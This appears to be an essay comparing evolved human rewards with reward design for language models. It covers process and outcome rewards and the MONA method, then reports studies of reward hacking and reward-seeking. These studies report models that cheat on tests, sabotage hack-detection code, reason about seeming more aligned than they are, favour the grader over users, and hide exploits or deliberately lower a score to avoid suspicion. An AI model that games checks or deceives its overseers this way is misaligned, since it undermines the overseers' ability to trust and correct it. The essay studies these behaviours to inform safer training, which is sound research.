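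Limiting the number of children may have been advantageous earlier in history. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. They found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced.

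In modern Sweden, a person who wanted only descendants, and who knew what most adults know about having them, would have left more descendants than a person with ordinary human desires. This is the best evidence that a more distal reward would now do better. It is only weak evidence about whether such a reward would have worked in a world where many children died from dangers that people only half understood.

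### One reward for many ways of keeping warm

Humans live in the Arctic, in deserts, in rainforests and in cities, and have fed themselves by hunting, herding, farming and paid work. Everywhere, they enjoy rich food, warmth, sex, company and respect. Warmth shows why the level of a reward matters. Rayo and Robson note that a hot drink is pleasant when the body is too cold, and a cold drink when it is too hot. Because this reward depends on the state of the body, people can get it from furs, a fire or a heated flat. An instinct to build one kind of shelter would have tied them to places with the right materials.

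The spread of our species is therefore strong evidence that human rewards did better than fixed instincts would have, but much weaker evidence that the rewards caused the spread. Chimpanzees also like sweet fruit, sex and company, yet they live only in tropical Africa. Most of the difference must come from intelligence and from culture, which lets people pass on the design of a parka or a method of removing poison from a root. Human rewards left people free to use that knowledge. A desire for descendants would have left them even freer, so the spread of the species does not help us decide which of the two is the better reward.

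### Status and reproduction

Respect is a good test of an intermediate reward, because a society can grant it for almost anything. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, men with more prestige have more children within marriage and fewer of their children die, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. The strongest link seems to be that they marry women who start having children earlier. Men earn prestige through hunting, public speaking, and newer skills such as dealing with markets and finding their way around town. A man who wants respect therefore has a reason to learn new skills as they come to earn it, which an inborn love of archery would not give him.

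Material wealth is not essential to having more children. Among BaYaka foragers in central Africa, men with more than one wife have more living children for their age, and *Polygyny without wealth* links having several wives to popularity in gift-giving games. In the historical parishes studied in *Fitness Consequences of Advanced Ancestral Age over Three Generations in Humans*, however, poor people who married and lived to at least 45 had fewer children than those from the middle and rich classes.

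In modern societies the link between status and number of children is weaker and is sometimes reversed. In the Chilean cohort described in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, which lived through the country's fall in birth rates, women of higher socioeconomic position had fewer children. The change is less complete for men than it looks. Liu and Lummaa (2013) point out that studies restricted to married people miss one of the main effects of status, because low-status Swedish men in middle age were at high risk of having no partner. In the Uppsala cohort, too, the children of better-off parents had more children themselves, mainly because fewer of the men were childless, but this effect had disappeared by the next generation.

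These studies fit the view that wanting status used to serve reproduction and now serves it less. But they measure people's status rather than their desire for it, and good health or skill could bring a man both respect and children whatever he wanted. Data on cognitive ability also complicate this interpretation. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, which removes much of the influence of family background. Men in the lowest group for cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than brothers with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more. In Iceland the relationship appears to be negative, as *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* notes. Swedes and Icelanders presumably have much the same inborn rewards, so the difference must come from their societies.

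### Mismatch and proxy failure

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposes an explanation for both the Tsimane and the Swedish results. People evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance family size against them, because for most of history wealth and status led to more surviving children. In a modern economy, people can gain far more by competing for jobs and education, while nearly all children survive and few people are too poor to have any. Parents therefore keep investing in success that no longer leads to more descendants. The Swedish data fit this account closely.

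The human population data support the claim about the present better than the claim about the past. The level of human rewards was right for foragers only if no feasible alternative would have left more descendants, and the studies of foragers and farmers show only that status and reproduction were correlated. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that families in traditional societies were close to the size that maximises fitness, along with a study that found otherwise. Inner conflict is also not always a sign of mismatch, since displeasure at leaving a steak uneaten may have been useful when it evolved.

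A species can become mismatched to its environment through its own pursuit of a reward, as well as through outside changes such as an ice age. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) describe how this happens in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. The tails were a proxy for having fewer rats, but paying for them led people to breed rats, so the number of tails no longer reliably indicated a decline in rats.

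John and colleagues argue that complex systems can hardly avoid using proxies. The goal may be impossible to observe, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing consistently between options requires a single scale. Pressure towards failure arises when something rewards or selects for the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. The more of these ways there are, the more likely it is that one of them takes little effort. Their main example in the brain is addictive drugs. Dopamine normally helps to mark what is worth doing, but a drug raises it directly, so the brain comes to overvalue the drug and everything connected with it.

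The same process could explain much of modern eating. People liked sweetness, so they bred sweeter fruit and learned to refine sugar, until sweetness was no longer a sign of ripe fruit. On this view, people's skill at getting rewards helped break the link between reward and fitness. If so, failures should get worse as that skill improves, whereas mismatch alone predicts failures only where conditions differ from the past. Figures on obesity and birth rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because skill and conditions changed together.

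John and colleagues describe a pressure towards proxy failure that other forces can hold in check. A proxy can stay reliable if nobody can produce it without also serving the goal. Prestige among the Tsimane may be such a proxy, since a man cannot easily fake years of successful hunting in front of his neighbours. People also resist their own impulses, with help from laws and customs. In 2022 about 84% of adults were not obese, although many of them could have afforded to eat far more. Finally, proxies drift less when selection acts on whatever sets them, which happens with human rewards only over many generations.

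Ainslie accepts that rewards become outdated but thinks they are more adaptable than this account suggests. People can come to value something because it makes a good story, such as the idea that eating a certain food is morally wrong or that a painting is by Matisse. These goals can be rewarding without predicting anything in the outside world, but they have to be easy to grasp and stand out from the alternatives. Ainslie also suggests that an addiction differs from an ordinary goal only in that the preference for it is temporary.

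This would explain how people with similar inborn rewards can admire large families in one century and small ones in the next. But it does not restore the link between reward and fitness, and may weaken it, because a reward that can attach to any good story can attach to one that reduces reproduction. By Ainslie's test, someone who steadily prefers to have two children does not have a hijacked reward. The preference is a failure only by the standard of reproductive fitness, which the person has no particular reason to share.

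### Wanting two or three children

If sex were the only reward connected with reproduction, contraception should have reduced births much further than it has. Many people stop using it because they want a child. The desire for children is a fairly distal reward that leaves parents free to find their own ways of raising them.

A desire for children is easier to satisfy than a desire for descendants. The UN's population fund surveyed 14,000 people in 14 countries, and according to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, most of them considered two or three children ideal. Nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted, or none. Money and other obstacles therefore explain part of the low birth rate, but even if everyone had their ideal family, most would stop at two or three children, whereas in the Swedish data more children always meant more descendants.

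Parents also seem to want each child to do well by the standards of the people around them. In *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, Lawson and Mace (2010) examined how much economic hardship British mothers felt as their families grew. Poorer mothers felt the most added hardship from a second child, but wealthier and better-educated mothers felt the most from each later child, even though they could best afford one. This makes sense if the reward depends on the child's prospects and wealthy parents have standards for those prospects that are expensive to meet.

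Evolution may explain why people have only a weak desire for many children. While sex reliably led to births, a strong additional desire for a fifth or sixth child would have changed little, so selection for it would have been weak. Similarly, an animal that likes sex needs no separate taste for courtship. Surveys cannot confirm this explanation because they do not show how much of the wish for two or three children is inborn and how much comes from custom.

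### How fast selection could adjust

Now that people can choose how many children to have, differences in how much they want children affect how many they have. If those differences are heritable, selection should favour people who want more. As an example of a similar correction, Ainslie cites a gene, common in some populations, that makes alcohol less attractive. The Swedish study found that a person's number of children is a good guide to long-term fitness, with a correlation of 0.84, which supports using birth records to measure current selection. But the study contained no genetic data, so it cannot show that people's inborn desires are changing.

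A simple calculation suggests that any effect would still be too small to see. Suppose 1% of people carry an inherited trait that leads them to have 10% more children than others, and they always pass it on to their children. After four generations, about 1.5% of people would carry it. It would take 48 generations to reach half the population, or about 1,300 years if a generation lasts 27 years. The continuing fall in birth rates is therefore no evidence against selection being at work.

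Selection might also change something other than the desire for children. Goodman and colleagues report that studies of traditional and modern populations consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. Starting earlier helps a family line if it leads to more children in total or if the population is growing. In a population below replacement, a line that reproduces sooner without having more children shrinks faster. Diets, jobs and contraceptives all changed within the lifetimes of the people born in Uppsala, so selection may be adjusting human desires to conditions that will be gone long before the adjustment is complete.

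## Experiments on training rewards for language models

Language-model training is a quick way to test the tradeoff between proximal and distal rewards. A developer can change a model's reward in an afternoon and measure the effect, whereas evolution takes many generations to change what people find rewarding.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a task, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer, a person or another model. In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces or discourages each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

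If the reward depends only on the final result, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time. When an attempt succeeds, every step in it gets the same credit, including any mistakes. A distal reward caused the same problems for the rat, but a language model can make millions of attempts and has already been trained on text showing how people solve similar problems.

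Developers have tried rewards at three levels.

| Reward for | What the grader has to judge | What the model can work out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Each step (process reward) | Whether the step is correct | How to produce steps that the grader recognises as good |
| Each step, by an overseer who looks ahead (approval) | Whether the step is likely to help later | How to carry out plans that make sense to the overseer |
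| The final result (outcome reward) | Whether the finished work passes | Any route to a pass, including routes nobody foresaw |

### Steps against results

Early comparisons suggested that outcome rewards were enough to get correct answers but not correct reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that rewarding final answers led to similar error rates on school maths problems as rewarding reasoning steps, and needed fewer human labels. But models often reached a correct answer through a faulty step. With feedback on steps, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

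Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in maths solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one grader on these judgements and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each competition maths problem. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the answer grader for 72.4%. The graders only chose among finished attempts, however. Training a model against a grader is a much harder test of it, because the model can learn to write whatever the grader overrates.

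The Chinese company DeepSeek made the case for outcome rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero with simple programs that checked whether the answer was right and the layout correct. The model's success rate on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without any reward for doing so. DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and gave three reasons for dropping them:

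- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps.
- A learned grader invites reward hacking, and retraining the grader to keep up costs more computing power and complicates the work.

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek gave the next model an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced the model's performance.

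A later paper, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), suggests that process rewards caused trouble partly because developers added them up. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to each easy correct step and 0.1 to a wrong one. When the scores are summed, three correct steps earn 2.7, but ten easy steps followed by a wrong one earn 9.1, so the model learns to pad its solutions. If a solution is instead worth only as much as its worst step, the padded one earns 0.1. In the paper's experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost at once. Training on the minimum reached the same accuracy as training on outcome rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained on the minimum and also received outcome rewards on a tenth of its problems.

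The padded solution is an example of a wider problem. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. Rewarding a good intermediate step makes it an end for the agent, though people want it only as a means.

One way to avoid this is to derive the step rewards from results, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Their grader learns only from whether final answers are right, but it assigns credit to each word. They keep updating it as the model changes to make it harder to exploit. Compared with outcome rewards alone, their method needed 2.5 times fewer samples and raised final performance by 6.9%. It requires neither labelled steps nor a definition of a step, which answers two of DeepSeek's objections.

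Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, added a reward for progress to tasks that take many actions, such as shopping on a simulated website. After each attempt, the model estimates what fraction of the task it completed, φ. The bonus is

max(φ − Φ, 0)

where Φ is the best average success rate the model has so far reached on that task. If the model finds the right product but fails to buy it, it might estimate φ at 0.6. With Φ at 0.25, the attempt earns a bonus of 0.35. Once the model succeeds 90% of the time, no attempt can earn more than 0.1. The proximal reward therefore fades as the distal one becomes easier to earn, which is the kind of schedule that the searches in small grid worlds struggled to find.

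The method beat GRPO with outcome rewards by 18.3% on household tasks, 15.4% on shopping, 27.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9% on Minesweeper. The bonus accounts for only part of this gain, because the model also wrote down lessons from its attempts and reread them later. The bonus depends on the model's estimate of its own progress. In one version, Zhang and colleagues reward the model for correctly predicting whether an attempt succeeded, but nothing checks φ itself, so a model might learn to overestimate its progress.

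In all three studies, the best results came from using process rewards alongside outcome rewards rather than in place of them. The process rewards sped up learning, and the outcome reward limited the damage when the grader misjudged a step.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Outcome rewards work well in mathematics because a program can check the answer. In many other tasks, the model can influence the check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA*, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for such cases. Training is myopic (short-sighted) because it credits each step only with the reward for that step. An overseer provides foresight by rewarding steps that look likely to help later, without waiting to see whether they do.

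In the main example, a language model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution. Another model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the difficult cases. The first model then writes a program and gets a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes.

Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set would both score 1 for correctness. The model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The credit for the test-writing step is then:

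| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| MONA | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. The model trained this way learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, although both models were scored in the same way. Both tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

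MONA removes the incentive to write bad tests, but as the table shows, it does not teach the model to write thorough ones either. It does not otherwise change the model's habits, so this success depended partly on those habits already being reasonable.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about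 as well as a model can without using nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

The third experiment used a small grid world where the agent's task was to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the published data. Ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of runs and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

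That near-perfect result relied on an overseer that already knew the value of every move. When Heath replaced it with a learned overseer, the best run still showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath's training runs were also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might improve the agent or bring the hacking back.

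The overseer's approval gives the agent foresight, as potentials do for a planner that sees one step ahead, but it also passes on the overseer's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example of a loss is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. MONA also cannot prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Because of these limits, Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future systems that people cannot reliably evaluate, and not for the models of early 2025.

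The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because the model learned to influence the copy. The method's safety comes from replacing real outcomes with an overseer's predictions. An evolved reward, by contrast, summarises what happened to ancestors, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

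### Instructions that change what a reward teaches

A model can also learn more from a reward than the behaviour being rewarded. Anthropic researchers showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early and signal that every test had passed. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these cheats.

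The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear better aligned than it was.

One remedy was to change the instructions and leave the reward alone. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. With such an instruction, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Permission probably helps because the model no longer learns from cheating to be the kind of model that ignores instructions.

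In a harmless example of inoculation prompting, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered English questions in English, but still in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model had less to learn about it.

In these experiments, the model learned something different even though the reward and the rewarded behaviour stayed almost the same. This suggests that a designer has more to choose than which events to reward. Nothing in the animal experiments corresponds to this, because a rat cannot be told why sugar is rewarding.

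Inoculation is only a partial remedy. The model still cheats during training, and Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later found that such methods can hide misbehaviour until something in a prompt triggers it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried another approach in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects a hack, they confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models this also removed hacks that the monitor had missed, whereas penalising detected hacks can teach a model to avoid detection.

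### Models that side with the grader

Besides learning particular cheats, a model may start to aim at the grader's approval in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims at what they want. Asking the model or describing the grader in a prompt does not help much, because a capable model may recognise the test.

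The researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how an AI behaves. If F is the feature in question, the measure is

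grader gap = (rate of F when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate of F when users prefer it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's taste. The second party is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap between two parties grew during training whenever one of them was the grader. The gap between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

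The next test was for honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: the grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

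The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A safety test that the model believed was a test of honesty would therefore have made it look more honest than it was. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asks a checkpoint from late in training for a random odd number. Stray text near the request mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

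The evidence so far comes from one training run, o3's, and may not apply to all training with outcome rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the invented documents may not have changed its behaviour enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many attempts to get the documents to work, and that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

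### Test models and released models

Much of the evidence about reward hacking comes from models or tasks that researchers built to produce it. Farquhar and colleagues told their model that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught theirs how to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit. These experiments show what models can learn from a reward, but not how often they learn it in practice.

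Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average grader gap for one feature of programming style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the trained one for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This difference between the models matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking.

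Models also differ in how readily they learn to hack. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce hacking by reinforcement learning. The group suspects this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of hacking.

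Released models do hack their rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways that current models routinely try to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program, training on the test data and playing down problems. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, citing the reports published with recent leading models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that the model hid exploits in its early submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same setup.

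Højmark and colleagues collect other signs that models take account of graders. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that accessed the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled attempts, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader.

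These observations establish hacking and awareness of graders, but not that models seek reward as a general goal. A model that always skips difficult tests may have learned only that trick. So far, the clearest results from the measurement that distinguishes a trick from a general goal come from unreleased checkpoints without safety training and from models that Redwood had trained to cheat.

### Why varied training may favour a general goal

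Suppose a model can earn reward either by learning a separate skill for each kind of task or by working out what the grader wants and providing it. The second approach is useful for every kind of task, so it may spread more easily when training includes many kinds.

A habit spreads in training much as an inherited trait spreads in a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this form for training with outcome rewards. The change in the probability of a response is proportional to its current probability multiplied by a measure of how well it and similar responses score, plus noise. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, and g the extra reward that this reasoning brings on average. Without the noise, the simplest such equation is

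dp/dt = η p(1 − p) g

where η is the speed of learning. The log-odds of the habit, ln(p/(1 − p)), then rise at the constant rate ηg for as long as g stays the same.

But g shrinks as the model learns the separate skills, because reasoning about the grader then adds less. *Physics of RL*, an essay on an online forum, models this race between the general habit and the separate skills. A simplified version shows the main effect. Suppose the model has 10 units of training, divided equally among N kinds of task. The habit carries over completely from one kind to another, but the separate skills do not carry over at all. In each kind of task, ηg starts at 1 and decays as e^(−t), where t is the training on that kind of task. Adding up the effect over all of them, the log-odds rise by

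N(1 − e^(−10/N))

If the model starts by reasoning about the grader in one attempt in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Kinds of task | Rise in log-odds | Share of attempts with the habit after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 36% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 93% |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. A model trained on one kind of task soon masters it and the habit stops being useful, whereas a model trained on a hundred never gets far with any separate skill, so the habit stays useful throughout. The result also depends on how often the model shows the habit at the start. If it does so in 1% of attempts, ten kinds of task are enough to raise that to 85%. The research group Geodesic makes a similar point with its own toy model, in which reinforcement learning amplifies existing tendencies.

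Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this way of thinking as Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking.

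The prediction depends on assumptions that may not hold. If separate skills also carry over between tasks, the general habit loses its advantage. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many tasks, so varied training should favour ordinary general abilities as well as reward-seeking. Knowing that a grader rewards working programs does not enable a model to write one. If reasoning about the grader helps only a model that already has the separate skill, g may be small from the start. *Physics of RL* treats the two abilities as independent and calls this unrealistic.

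The argument resembles the claim that distal rewards do better when environments vary, as when a rat rewarded for being well fed can switch from fruit to seeds. In both cases, variety favours aiming at whatever stays the same. But the claim about animals concerns which reward a designer should build in, while the argument about language models concerns which goal a model will learn from the reward it gets. The developer hopes that the constant across a hundred training tasks is the wish to have each task done properly. However, a grader is also present in every task, and training changes the model according to the grader's scores.

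More varied tasks can correct a goal that is too narrow. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Putting the coin in different places would make that habit fail. Varying the tasks doesn't make reward-seeking fail during training, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores at least as well as one that does what the developer intended, and better wherever the grader is wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of goals with this advantage. It also suggests why inoculation prompting may help, since a model that follows its instructions scores closer to a reward-seeker if the instructions permit whatever the grader rewards.

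## Arguments from human evolution to the design of AI

Developers often cannot tell what goal a model has learned, so some writers on AI safety look to human evolution for a precedent, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Pessimists stress that natural selection favoured people who left descendants but produced people who like sweets and use contraception. Optimists stress that most people grow up to care about their families and friends.

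Both lessons depend on analogy. An argument by analogy starts from two cases that share some features and concludes that they share another. It works only if the shared features produce the additional one. For example, a drug that cures mice may well cure people if it acts on chemistry that both have, but sharing an unrelated feature, such as ears, doesn't support that conclusion.

Human evolution is also a single case, so it can refute a general rule, such as "an agent always comes to want what its training selected for", but it cannot show how often the rule fails or how badly. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist asks why anyone would give up on making AI safe because of a comparison with biology, without studying in detail how machine learning works.

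### From sugar to sucralose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". A taste for sugar spread because ancestors who had it ate fruit and reproduced, but the taste itself does not include that purpose. Similarly, a toaster does not contain its designer's intelligence and will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf.

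Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Based on AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced.
2. It did so indirectly, by favouring tastes that led to more offspring in the conditions of the time.
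3. People therefore pursue what they like, whether or not it helps them reproduce.
4. When people gained more control over their surroundings, they made things that satisfy the tastes without serving fitness, such as sucralose.
5. Training shapes an AI in a similarly indirect way, by favouring behaviour that scores well.
6. An AI trained to be helpful will therefore almost certainly end up with some other goal, which it will pursue in harmful ways once it has enough power.

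The first four steps of the argument are about humans, and the figures on obesity and birth rates broadly support them. The argument depends mainly on the claim that training resembles natural selection. Its conclusion is also too strong, because one example supports only the claim that an AI may end up with some other goal, not that it almost certainly will.

The summary describes two ways for such an AI to go wrong. An AI trained to win people's approval might drug them so that they express happiness. That would be reward hacking, since the reward was for the wrong thing. Or the AI might have learned a strange preference that happened to coincide with approval. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. For example, researchers trained an agent to move a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in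 the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

Soares argues that good behaviour in training does little to rule this out. In an interview with Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares imagines an observer of ancient humans with two theories. One is that humans care about reproduction, and the other is that they care about things that happen to lead to it. Both predict that smarter humans will have more children, so the observer learns nothing from seeing this happen. In terms of probability,

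odds afterwards = odds before × P(good behaviour | right goal) / P(good behaviour | wrong goal)

and if both probabilities are close to 1, the odds stay the same.

This is correct only if a wrong goal rarely causes visible misbehavior. Suppose an AI with a wrong goal would visibly misbehave in a tenth of sufficiently varied tests. It would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing 20 independent tests, so 20 passes would multiply the odds that an AI has the right goal by about eight. Passing varied tests is therefore evidence against many wrong goals, but not against the goal of pleasing whoever grades the tests.

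Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in a critique listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. As data, Soares points to chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions, although the same chatbots, when asked, answer that they should tell such a user to get some sleep. But he accepts that this case is ambiguous, because training that rewards a thumbs-up from users may have rewarded flattery, in which case the fault lay in the reward.

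### Two ways to match evolution with training

The comparison between evolution and training has two versions, which lead to different lessons.

| In human evolution | If training corresponds to evolution | If training corresponds to one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | The developer's choice of reward and learning method |
| Fitness | The training reward | What the developer wants |
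| The inborn liking for sugar | A goal that the model learns | The reward function |
| What a person learns in life | What the model learns after training | What the model learns in training |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the version in the middle column. In the right-hand version, evolution is a designer that chose mostly proximal rewards, and the evidence about how training shapes goals comes from what people learn to want as they grow up. The main replies to the pessimistic argument are either objections to the middle version or arguments for the right-hand one.

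### Whether fitness was ever a goal

Kaj Sotala disputes the first step of the pessimistic argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). The reply runs as follows:

1. Selection acts on traits, and it favours different traits as conditions change.
2. Fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait.
3. Evolution therefore never trained people to pursue fitness.
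4. It did favour people who wanted sex, wanted children and protected them, and people still want these things.
5. A developer can reward the same thing throughout training, so an AI should keep its goal at least as reliably as people have kept theirs.

Sotala illustrates the second step with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the pale version of a gene, 48 have one pale and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses, the number of copies passed on per original copy, are 45 and 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and these numbers only measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. *Concepts of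 fitness and selection* (2013) supports this view, arguing that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of the four definitions it examines.

A reader's comment on Sotala's essay objects that cause and effect run differently in nature than in selective breeding. A breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which individuals reproduce. In England's industrial cities, soot changed which moths the birds could see, and the population's colour changed according to which moths survived. The moths became darker, then paler again when the air cleared, but at each stage the favoured moths were the ones that survived and reproduced better. It is therefore reasonable to say that selection favoured survival and reproduction rather than any particular colour.

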